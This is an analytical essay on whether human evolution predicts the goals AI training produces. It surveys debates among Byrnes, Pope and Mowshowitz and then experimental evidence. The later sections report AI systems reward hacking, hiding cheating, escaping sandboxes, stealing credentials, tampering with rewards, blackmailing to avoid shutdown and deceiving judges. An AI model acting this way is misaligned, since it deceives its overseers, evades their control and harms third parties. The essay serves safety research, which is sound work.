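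Another participant doubted that the book, which is for a general audience, draws this distinction so carefully. Gillen's reading is more charitable and makes for a better argument, but it also means that evolution gives the conclusion less support. The dispute is about whether developers can find and fix a system's unwanted goals in time. Human history provides little evidence on that, because nobody was inspecting human brains for goals that departed from fitness and correcting them.

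The economist Robin Hanson thinks the argument proves too much. In his Overcoming Bias post *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, he points out that human descendants will also change through selection and learning. If nothing in a mind's past lets anyone predict what it will want later, he argues, we should expect our own changed descendants to kill anyone weaker. Some people told him that AI is different because it changes faster, but he thinks culture changes human values quickly too.

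A reply under the review compares values to the design of an engine. Random changes to the blueprint will ruin the engine, but a knowledgeable engineer can change it without doing so. In the same way, people who value fun can deliberately raise or make others who value it. This answers Hanson in the case of human children. But AI developers also make deliberate changes, so the comparison supports the book only if those developers understand their systems too poorly to count as engineers. Yudkowsky and Soares believe this, for reasons that have little to do with evolution.

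### The argument without evolution

Much of the case for caution doesn't depend on human evolution. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. Its reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A rule that gives 1 for reaching anything red would have produced the same rewards in every maze. A perfect record in training therefore doesn't show whether the agent will look for doors or red things in a maze with a blue door and a red chair.

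With more features, there are more possible goals. Suppose every door in training is red, tall, rectangular and set in a wall, and has a handle, while nothing else in the mazes has any of these features. The agent might seek things with any one of the five features or any combination of them, which makes 31 possible goals that would all lead to the same performance in training. If the developers add blue doors, this is no longer true of the 16 goals that involve redness, which leaves 15.

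Developers can keep ruling out goals in this way. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* considers this their great advantage over selection, because they can supply as much detailed feedback as they like. But there are situations they can't safely create. As one participant in the discussion of MacAskill's review pointed out, developers can't run a realistic test of what a system would do with absolute power. They could try to trick the system into believing it had such power, but a capable system might not believe them.

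In Clearer Thinking's interview, Soares applies the same reasoning to our ancestors. One theory is that they cared about reproduction itself, and another is that they cared about other things and would one day invent birth control. Both theories predict that clever people in the ancestral environment would have many children, so having many children doesn't show which theory is right. Soares thinks that the helpfulness of today's AI systems is equally uninformative, and that it is worth studying cases where the theories predict different behavior, such as chatbots that encourage a user's delusions although they can explain why they shouldn't.

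Barnett and colleagues object that one could reason this way about anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone. The cookies fit both theories, but the second is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. They also consider the misbehaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail and flattery, all too human rather than a sign of an alien mind.

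The cookie example shows that fitting the record isn't enough to make either the hopeful theory or the alarming one worth believing. People trust a colleague because they know a great deal about human beings in general. To trust an AI system in the same way, they would need to know which goals its learning process tends to produce when several fit the record. Even the pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* accepts that such knowledge can settle a case. If a search picks the shortest program that does a certain kind of arithmetic correctly up to some huge number, he expects that program to be correct for larger numbers too, although countless longer programs are correct up to the same number and wrong beyond it.

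People who know exactly what inclusive fitness is still don't pursue it, whereas the maze agent might head for red things only because it is too simple to understand what a door is. Byrnes considers the human example useful against the view that a sufficiently clever learner must want whatever its training rewarded. Soares notes that clever people are eager to correct their beliefs, but not to give up their tastes for the sake of fitness.

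Human drives were in place long before anyone could have understood fitness. Sotala objects that developers, by contrast, could train an AI system on one explicit goal from the start. A system that already understood what its developers wanted might adopt that as its goal. But it might also have a different goal and pursue the developers' aims only to get through training, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. The training record would look the same in both cases.

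## Which part of machine learning resembles evolution, and which a lifetime

In the argument from human evolution, training a network is a kind of natural selection. But training also resembles childhood, because a network, like a child's brain, changes a little with each of many experiences and may end up with goals that nobody wrote into it. Developers who want to predict those goals would get different answers from the history of our species than from how individual people come to care about things.

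### Three ways to match the parts

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes breaks the comparison with evolution into three claims. The first is that people write an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, which automatically searches for an inner one. The second is that the outer algorithm does most of the design work, so people don't understand the inner algorithm it finds. The third is that the inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, just as a person can answer a hard question without having to "procreate a few generations" first.

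Byrnes prefers to compare the genome with computer code. For a program that learns to play Pac-Man, the genome corresponds to the code that runs the training, childhood to the training run, and the adult to the trained program. Engineers take the place of natural selection. Other writers compare natural selection with the whole research field, in which people try many training methods and keep the ones that work.

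| In biology | Training as evolution | Training as a lifetime | Research field as evolution, training run as a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers, who design on purpose | Researchers and companies, who try many designs and keep some |
| Genome | The network's parameters | The training code, including the reward function | The training code, including the reward function |
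| Brain | The finished network at work | The parameters, which training adjusts | The parameters, which training adjusts |
| Reward signal | Whatever the network uses to rate its own plans | The reward or loss that the code computes | The reward or loss that the code computes |
| Fitness | The loss or reward in training | What the engineers intend | Whatever gets a design kept and copied |
| Expected learned goals | Proxies that went with good scores in training | Things that reward strengthened during training | The same, but under reward functions that the field has selected |

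Byrnes argues that automated search is a good way to find algorithms that take little compute to run but are extremely complicated, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm may run for weeks but rests on a few simple principles, so people have always written learning algorithms themselves, and he expects them to continue. He also expects a human-level system to keep learning while it thinks, as people do in the middle of a conversation. That prediction looks less certain than it did when he wrote, in the GPT-3 era, because language models have become far more capable while their parameters stay fixed during use.

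A mapping should also help to predict something other than disaster. In one online discussion, a defender of the evolution mapping pointed out that antibiotic-resistant bacteria lose out to ordinary bacteria when no antibiotic is present, much as networks made more resistant to inputs designed to fool them tend to do worse on normal ones. A critic replied that such parallels are easy to find afterwards. Engineers have borrowed ideas from the brain, such as the layout of image-recognition networks, but the critic knew of no advance in deep learning that came from thinking about evolution. This favours the lifetime mapping only slightly, because a good source of engineering ideas may still be a poor guide to goals.

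### What selection can reach

Quintin Pope has made the most detailed case for comparing training to a lifetime. One of his reasons is that selection changes only the genome, which specifies how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. The connections between nerve cells store what the brain has learned. Gradient descent changes a network's parameters, which, like those connections, store what the network has learned, including any goals.

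The difference in the number of steps is enormous. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.26 billion updates before selection has changed the genome once. If a boy learns to love gambling, selection can't correct him. At most, he has fewer children, and the gene variants that made gambling attractive become very slightly rarer. Pope compares this to getting a plane to land at a particular airport when one can change only the shape of its fuselage, before takeoff. (Selection was also steering towards a concept that no ancestor had.)

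Gradient descent can correct a network at every step by adjusting the parameters that produced a bad answer. This is an advantage, but it doesn't provide the same access to the network's goals. When two goals score equally well, as with the maze agent that might be seeking doors or red things, gradient descent has no basis for replacing one with the other.

Pope's next reason concerns information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, or about 750 megabytes, and only part of it affects the brain. A brain has about 100 trillion connections. GPT-3, by now a small model, had 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 450 times the size of the genome. Pope argues that the number of parameters strongly affects how a system learns, so a large network should be compared with a brain.

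Yudkowsky draws a gloomier conclusion from the same bottleneck. He argues that selection has to find simple solutions because so little information fits into a genome, and that gradient descent will find stranger ones. Pope answers that gradient descent already has a strong bias towards simple solutions. Neither conclusion follows from the sizes alone, but the sizes do suggest that developers have much more room to be specific than selection had.

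Finally, what a brain has learned is lost at death, so each child has to learn afresh in the world it is born into. Pope thinks that people who cite human evolution overlook this when they describe humans as a system that was trained in the ancestral environment and then behaved differently in the modern one. Nobody alive today grew up in the ancestral environment. A woman who loves ice cream acquired the taste by eating it and enjoying it. In the analogy, she is a new training run on new data, and two systems with different training will usually behave more differently from each other than one system does in two situations. Comparing ancient and modern people would therefore exaggerate how much a trained network's behaviour changes when its input is new.

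This explains ice cream well but is less convincing for inventions that people take up as adults. A woman who was thirty when the contraceptive pill came out had formed most of her wishes before it existed, and used it to pursue them. She went on learning, but her case is much closer to a trained system being given a new option.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about AI, was not reassured by the point about fresh training runs. He argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) that if people's goals depend entirely on the details of their upbringing, then an AI system's goals will depend just as much on the details of its training, which developers keep changing. This baffled Pope, who didn't see where else a system's goals could come from. Both have a point, because developers can control the details of training, but that control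 helps only as far as they know what effect the details have.

Pope once gave roughly 60% of the evidential weight to how people acquire values in a lifetime, 4% to evolution and 36% to everything else. He later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning. He also noted that our species evolved only once, while there are billions of people to study. But these people are far from independent evidence, because they have nearly the same genome and much the same drives.

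### Why human abilities jumped

Pope also uses the loss of learning at death to explain the "sharp left turn" in human history, when people's abilities suddenly outran anything selection had built into them. Brains had long been getting better at learning, but this made little difference until people began to teach their children, because each generation had to start over. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns, that is still about 126,000 brain updates per step of selection, so Pope estimates that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

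The calculation treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection, which is little more than a guess. Pope thinks a brain update is probably worth more. But even if it were worth only a hundredth as much, culture would still be more than a thousand times faster.

On this account, human abilities jumped because culture began to preserve some of what brains learned, almost all of which had been going to waste, and not because the brain itself suddenly improved. AI developers have no comparable waste to recover, because they put most of their computing power into a single large training run instead of millions of small ones that they then delete. Pope argues that to repeat the human jump for the same reasons, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose reward has nothing to do with human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process,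 and leave it unsupervised, which he compares to a car maker using landmines as hubcaps.

Mowshowitz objected that nothing so extreme is necessary, since an inner learner only has to be better than the outer process at whatever matters. He added that selection has always supervised culture to some extent, for example by keeping celibate religious communities small. This worked better when culture changed slowly, and now selection can't keep up. Pope replied that his conditions were for the same thing to happen by the same mechanism, not for every way that training could go wrong. The reply is fair, but it leaves open how likely the other ways are.

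A later commenter on Pope's essay wondered whether reasoning models come close to meeting his conditions. These models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers reward them for correct answers. If the chain of thought is like a life, the reward arrives only at its end, as fitness does. Another commenter pointed out two differences. Training can change the model in response to what it wrote along the way, whereas selection has no access to what an animal saw or thought. The model also starts each new problem with whatever it has already learned about human values.

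Pope thinks AI could advance very quickly, either because AI systems help with AI research or because they seek out new data to learn from. Mowshowitz considers both very similar to what culture did for humans. He argues that if thousands of fast copies of a system could do a human researcher's work, progress might speed up by several orders of magnitude within a few years, which seems sudden enough for a sharp left turn. Pope replies that a sharp left turn also requires good behaviour to break down, and he sees no reason why faster research should cause that.

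Pope and Mowshowitz also disagree about whether human history is evidence about the risk from AI. Pope says it is not. Mowshowitz asks us to imagine that civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and that people did mostly aim at genetic fitness. He argues that we would surely worry less about AI then, so the history we actually have should make us worry more.

Suppose someone starts with even odds that optimisation tends in general to produce sudden jumps, and thinks such a tendency would have made a human jump certain. If Pope is right about culture, the jump was, say, 90% likely even without that tendency, so observing it raises the 50% to only about 53%. But suppose this person is only half convinced by Pope's account, and thinks that if both the account and the general tendency are false, a jump had a 10% chance. The 50% then rises to about 67%. Mowshowitz is right that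 the human jump is some evidence, and its strength depends mostly on how well anyone understands the rise of culture.

### From intention to reward, and from reward to goal

Even if we compare training with a lifetime, a model can still learn unintended goals. The reward function may not match what the developer intended (a failure of outer alignment), or the model may learn a goal that differs from the reward function (a failure of inner alignment).

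A company might want an AI tutor to teach children fractions, and reward it for the number of stars each child gives the lesson. Children also give stars for easy lessons, so the reward differs from the intention. The tutor might learn to aim for making children laugh, because laughter usually came just before five stars, and that goal differs from both the reward and the intention. The two mismatches can also cancel out. If children usually gave five stars when they had understood something, the tutor might learn to aim for understanding, and keep explaining fractions properly to a child who would have given more stars for a joke.

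Byrnes shows how this could happen even to a careful designer. He imagines one called Ev, who creates humans on the African savannah 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and then adds drives, including pain to keep them from injuring themselves. To get them to eat sugary food, she puts a sweetness detector on the tongue and connects it to a reward that depends on how hungry they are. She tests her humans on the savannah, adjusts the settings until they eat sensibly, and leaves them alone for 100,000 years.

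When Ev looks again, people are drinking cola. Her reward function rewarded sweetness rather than nutrition, and on the savannah the difference hardly mattered. The drive to explore was supposed to get people out into the landscape, but it keeps some of them indoors playing open-world video games. Others care intensely about tattoos or the position of Jupiter, although Ev installed no drive for either. Some take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

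People like cola because Ev's reward function doesn't match her intention. They also learned to be interested in Jupiter, which no reward function specified. Ev could have foreseen soft drinks if she had considered what clever animals might do with sugar, but she would have had to consider a great many other possibilities too.

Pope concludes from the ice cream example that developers shouldn't reward AI systems for bad actions, since people wouldn't acquire the taste for ice cream without the reward. He grants that this is hard in practice, because the reward function is often a trained network and its developers don't know exactly what it rewards. The advice also works best while the developers are still watching, and Ev's humans met cola long after she had stopped checking. Byrnes expects that some AI systems will eventually act for long periods and invent new technology without anyone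 approving each step. Their developers would then be in much the same position as Ev.

### What has no counterpart in biology

Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict an enormous amount of human-written text. By the time developers first reward a model for being honest, it already has a detailed concept of honesty, which a newborn lacks. The model may still not care about honesty, but developers at least don't face natural selection's problem of shaping a mind that lacks the relevant concept.

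Developers can also choose the examples a model learns from, set the reward for each one, and go back and change it if the model learns the wrong lesson. Selection can't control what a child sees or attach a reward to a particular act of kindness. Parents can do a little of both, but they can only praise a child and hope the praise is rewarding.

Feedback also comes faster in machine learning than in evolution. In one discussion of the analogy, a participant estimated that it takes about fifty years to find out how many grandchildren someone has and about five months to finish a large training run, which makes the developers' cycle about 120 times shorter. The same participant pointed out that AI systems read and think much faster than people, so a system may do more thinking in those five months than a person does in a lifetime. The developers' advantage is therefore smaller if measured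 by how much a system can think between corrections.

Developers can save a copy of a network, test it in thousands of situations, and return to an earlier copy if they dislike the results. They can also train two copies with a single difference in the data to see what effect it has, which nobody can do with children. This is a good reason to give experiments on AI systems more weight than either biological analogy.

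### AI systems that design their successors

In all three mappings, people write the training code, but AI systems already do a growing share of this work. If AI systems start designing their own successors, and some designs are copied more than others, selection among them will no longer be just an analogy.

Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist, models this case in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. Each program proposes successors, and its own code determines how likely it is to propose each one. People decide how much computing power to give to a program's descendants, and this amount is the program's fitness. If the vector **y**(*t*) lists how much of each program there is in generation *t*, then

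$\mathbf{y}(t+1) = \mathbf{Q}\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{y}(t)$.

**F** multiplies the amount of each program by its fitness, and **Q** divides the result among the successors that program proposes. Mutations in DNA are mostly small and random, and later mutations can reverse them. A program, however, might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. Harris assumes that a lineage never returns to an earlier design, so the possible programs form a branching tree.

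Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, since every program could design a slightly worse successor. A program's long-run success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, roughly the average growth per generation of all its descendants together. For example, program A might have a fitness of 3 and descendants with a fitness of 1.5, while program B has a fitness of 1 and descendants with a fitness of 2. After four generations, A's lineage is still larger, at about 10 to 8. After five it is smaller, at about 15 to 16, and after twenty B's lineage makes up almost 99% of the total, so a company that chose A by comparing only the two original programs would have chosen the less successful lineage.

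Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy. A locked copy produces only copies of itself, so a good design survives even if all its redesigned successors are bad. High average fitness still doesn't guarantee safety, because one badly behaved program could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

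Selection may also favor programs that deceive their judges. Suppose people judge each program partly by what it can really do and partly by how good it seems, so its fitness is its capability plus its success at deceiving them. If capability can reach 10 and deception can reach 3, and the locking condition holds, average fitness approaches 13 as both approach their maximum. This can happen even if no program wants to deceive anyone, because programs whose answers happen to mislead their judges get more computing power, and so do their descendants.

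Harris suggests judging programs by objective tests instead of human opinion, which would remove the selection for deceiving human judges. Programs could still exploit flaws in the tests, and nobody has an objective test for much of what people want from AI systems, such as good advice. The result about deception also assumes that deception and capability evolve independently. If deceiving people took up computing power that a program needed for real work, programs might evolve to deceive less.

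The model leaves out communication between AI systems, the merging of their code, and the ability of programs to respond to how people behave. The last omission probably matters most for deception. A program that could work out what its judges like could design, in one step, a successor to please them. The programs in the model can only propose successors in fixed proportions, which selection then acts on.

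## What trained models show about learned goals

Researchers have since trained real agents that face the same ambiguity as the imaginary maze agent, which might be looking for doors or for red things. The results from these agents, and newer results from language models, are direct evidence of how a training criterion relates to what a system pursues. Whether or not training resembles natural selection, some of these results support parts of the argument from evolution and others weaken it.

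### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward when it reaches a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but the goal of getting the coin didn't.

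An agent that ignores coins still runs into many of them, so its success rate can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues' agent has two learned parts, a critic that estimates how good a situation is and an actor that picks the moves. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference. When the experimenters let the agent pass through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall. The actor had apparently learned to go right and the critic to value the wall, so even this small system had no single learned goal.

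A game with keys and chests is closer to the human case. The agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In new levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The agent learns to pursue keys more easily than opened chests because it comes across keys more often. Langosco and colleagues compare proxies like the keys to people's concern for food and love.

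These experiments establish the weak version of the argument, that a system trained on a reward won't necessarily pursue that reward, without relying on the analogy with evolution. They aren't evidence about systems that plan. Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and an agent that runs right out of habit would behave the same way.

The CoinRun problem was also easy to fix. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. Another agent, which had learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, was harder to fix. It kept relying on the location until the cheese's training positions covered quite a large area. In all these cases the experimenters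 knew which wrong goal to rule out, but developers of larger systems often won't know.

### Models that cheat on their tasks

A language model that writes code can get a high score by solving the problem or by switching off the tests it can't pass. Researchers call the second strategy reward hacking. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that models which learned to exploit flawed coding tasks in training also started to misbehave in tests unrelated to coding.

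In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. They trained the models on programming problems they had made vulnerable to three exploits. In one version, the prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. In another, the prompt didn't mention the exploits, but the researchers had already trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing them, such as invented news articles and research papers.

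All four models learned to cheat in most runs of the version with the prompt, and two learned it from the documents alone. Learning to cheat affected other behaviour much less consistently. In the four runs where models learned to cheat from the documents, their average rate of misbehaviour across six tests was 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of this came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate reached 65% in one run. The documents themselves may have caused some of the misbehaviour, because two models misbehaved more after reading them, before any reinforcement learning.

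This kind of spreading has no obvious counterpart in the argument from evolution, since a taste for sugar doesn't usually make a person more willing to frame a colleague. If such spreading is common, a small flaw in training could have wider effects than the sucralose example suggests. But it was too irregular in these models for anyone to have predicted with much confidence which ones would be affected.

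Cheating is common in recent models, too. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust.

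The model often took forbidden routes to a high score, but it is unclear why. It might have learned to pursue high scores as a goal, or it might have learned a collection of tricks that usually worked in training. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat.

### Testing for a wish to be rewarded

A model whose goal is to do what its users want behaves the same as one whose goal is a high score, as long as the grader, the program that scores them, rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

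Python programmers can build a list with an ordinary loop or with a shorter form called a comprehension, and neither is more correct. Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a model on synthetic documents in which graders reward comprehensions and users prefer loops. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then had both copies write code. If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points.

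The documents have to mention both the grader and the users, because a model that learned only about the grader might conclude that users like comprehensions too, and write them to please the users. Stating the preferences in the prompt doesn't work well either. One model given them this way followed the users' preferences because it expected graders to reward that.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on, while gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

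They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who prefer honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
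|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy broke its promise about 87% of the time even without any documents, so it was the belief that the grader rewards honesty that changed its behaviour. The method also gave sensible results on models whose motives the experimenters knew. They trained three models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, and each model's gaps on short Python tasks favoured the party it had learned to please. The openly available model gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 points in the grader's favour, and a version that had learned to cheat had a gap of 86 points.

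This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks its grader wants. The evidence comes mostly from coding tasks and a single training run, and the finished o3 may behave differently because it did have safety training. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured the grader.

Evidence from inside a network could show whether a model represents its grader. Højmark and colleagues summarise such work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5. Simple measurements of the model's internal activity showed that it distinguishes easily exploited training tasks from others, and that this distinction grew during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. The model therefore uses this representation, which is one requirement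 for saying that it "optimises" in the planning sense. But a model can represent its grader without valuing reward above all else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of their study, likewise treats this as evidence of awareness of a grader and not as a direct measurement of reward-seeking.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a more extreme case in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. At Anthropic, they trained a large model on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew were exploitable, to see what might happen if a developer made little effort to prevent cheating. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key, even after describing those computers as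 real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. The model they started from never carried out an unauthorised attack.

In tests without a clear grader, the new model seemed well behaved. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or to get reward beyond its current task. They tentatively conclude that it seeks little besides reward on that task.

Few people who understand inclusive fitness pursue it, but this model seems to pursue something very close to its training criterion. Turner's argument that reward doesn't generally become a learner's goal looks weaker for systems like this, which have a lot of information about how their developers train them. The lack of a concept of fitness and the delay in feedback were obstacles to a wish for fitness. Both may be absent for a language model, whose training data describes graders and which gets a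 score after every training task.

If so, the human case is a poor guide to whether a model will want what its training rewards. This isn't very reassuring, because graders only roughly measure what developers intend. Even a model that wanted exactly what its grader rewards, which would be a success of inner alignment, might attack a stranger's computer to get an answer key.

### Motives that look alike in training

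In December 2025 the AI safety researchers Mallen and Shlegeris proposed a "behavioral selection model" of AI motives. As *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of them, explains, it asks which patterns of thought lead a system to act in ways that cause training to keep those same patterns. There are at least three kinds:

- **Fitness-seekers** want reward itself, or something close to it, such as having influence after training.
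- **Schemers** are deceptively aligned, and behave well in training to gain power for some other long-term goal.
- **Kludges** are bundles of proxies that worked in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that only passes the known tests.

All of them can earn the same scores in training, but they may act very differently afterwards. Suppose a coding assistant discovers it can alter the program that monitors it. An assistant with a kludge of motives would probably ignore the opportunity, since none of its proxies involves monitors. A fitness-seeker would alter the program if that raised its score, and a schemer would do so if it expected to gain power without getting caught.

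Human drives are most like a kludge. The argument from evolution therefore reasonably illustrates one possibility in this model, but it doesn't show how likely it is compared with the others. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that wanting reward is only one of several similar motives, which carry different risks. Qi and colleagues' model looks more like a fitness-seeker than a kludge, because it took long series of new steps to get a high score. A schemer might have hidden its motives in the same tests, though they found no sign of this.

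The follow-up acknowledges that the selection model leaves out what a system might come to want by reflecting on its motives, and that this could be the most important influence. The model also leaves out culture, which supplies many human goals. AI systems that can remember and communicate more may influence each other in similar ways.

### Good behaviour that carried over

Models have sometimes kept behaving as their developers intended when conditions changed. The "sharp left turn" would be a much stronger prediction if they never had. In one set of fictional scenarios, AI models learn that an engineer is about to shut them down and have an opportunity to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him up to 96% of the time, but according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

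Anthropic now thinks the blackmail came mostly from pretraining on human text, and that later training failed to discourage it because that training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. If this is right, these models were not pursuing a proxy that training had rewarded. Natural selection did not start with a mind that had already read thousands of stories about blackmail, so the analogy with human evolution would not have suggested this cause.

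Some methods of correcting misbehaviour generalised much better than others. Anthropic first trained a model on examples of good behaviour in scenarios very similar to the test, which reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%. Training on conversations in which a *user* faces a moral dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice achieved the same improvement with 1/28 as much data, even though the model has to make the decision itself in the test.

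In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and stories about AI systems that behave admirably. This material was unrelated to the test, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Among smaller models, those that behaved better before a later round of reinforcement learning continued to behave better throughout it.

This is evidence against the claim that only abilities carry over to new situations. The model learned something general enough to apply to a dilemma it had never faced, much as a child who understands why stealing is wrong may see why fraud is wrong too. The result doesn't show that the model would still apply what it learned if it became much more capable, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the methods will continue to work as models improve.

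AI systems can do some of this repair work themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and giving in to users' attempts to bypass safeguards. The best methods significantly reduced the failures and mostly preserved the model's other abilities. They also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Human suggestions about where to start didn't improve the results.

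Nobody can go back and remove a harmful taste from a whole species, so these repairs support MacAskill's view that developers have advantages natural selection lacked. But the word "well-characterized" in the title is an important qualification, because the agents could improve a model's behaviour thanks to existing tests that measured each failure. If a scheming model behaved perfectly in every test, the agents would have no measured failure to reduce. *From personas to intentions* warns that training may improve a model's test results without changing its motives.

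Good behaviour in one kind of situation also doesn't guarantee it in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, because it had trained on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than later models did. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, broke into a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic has described four such incidents, including this one. It found the other three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, but missed this one because the search left out some evaluations with internet access.

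Outside the laboratory, an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to change his mind. Anthropic (2026) treats this as a warning sign and has searched for similar behaviour in simulations with models from six developers.

### Direct evidence and the analogy

One critic of the argument from evolution holds that evidence like this has made the analogy obsolete. Someone predicting the casualties of a particular war wouldn't rely on the average of all past wars if they knew the size of the armies and their weapons. On this view, human evolution may have been a reasonable guide in 2005, when nobody could study systems like today's, but researchers can now observe how a given training method generalises. The critic considers even poor evidence of that kind better than a loose comparison with a different process, and accepts only the weak version of the argument.

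One reply to the critic was that the underlying argument never depended on evolution. The argument is only that you can't tell from a system's low loss what it will do in new conditions. On this view, evolution is one example among several, and not the best one.

A better objection is that present models may not show what much more capable ones will do. Models that recognise tests already make test results less reliable as evidence. Suppose a model is equally likely to be well intentioned or a reward-seeker. A well-intentioned model passes every test, while a reward-seeker passes only those it detects. If a reward-seeker has an independent 50% chance of detecting each test, it has about a one in a million chance of passing all 20, so a perfect record is excellent evidence of good intentions. If the chance of detecting each test is 99%, it will pass all 20 about 82% of the time. A perfect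 record then raises the probability that the model is well intentioned only from 50% to about 55%.

METR has a similar worry about future models. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported the model's faults and would probably have noticed worse ones too. If future models had far fewer visible faults, METR might become more concerned, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR would need access to OpenAI's internal systems to find out whether they had.

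This objection limits what today's experiments can show, but it does little to restore the analogy. Human history includes a great increase in ability, which the experiments lack, but it is a sample of one. Researchers can instead compare models of increasing ability to see how each behaviour changes, though so far the trends conflict. Late copies of o3 gave more weight to their grader than early ones did, while newer Claude models stopped blackmailing engineers. Researchers can't confidently extend either trend to a system that could overpower its developers, because no model has yet been in that position.
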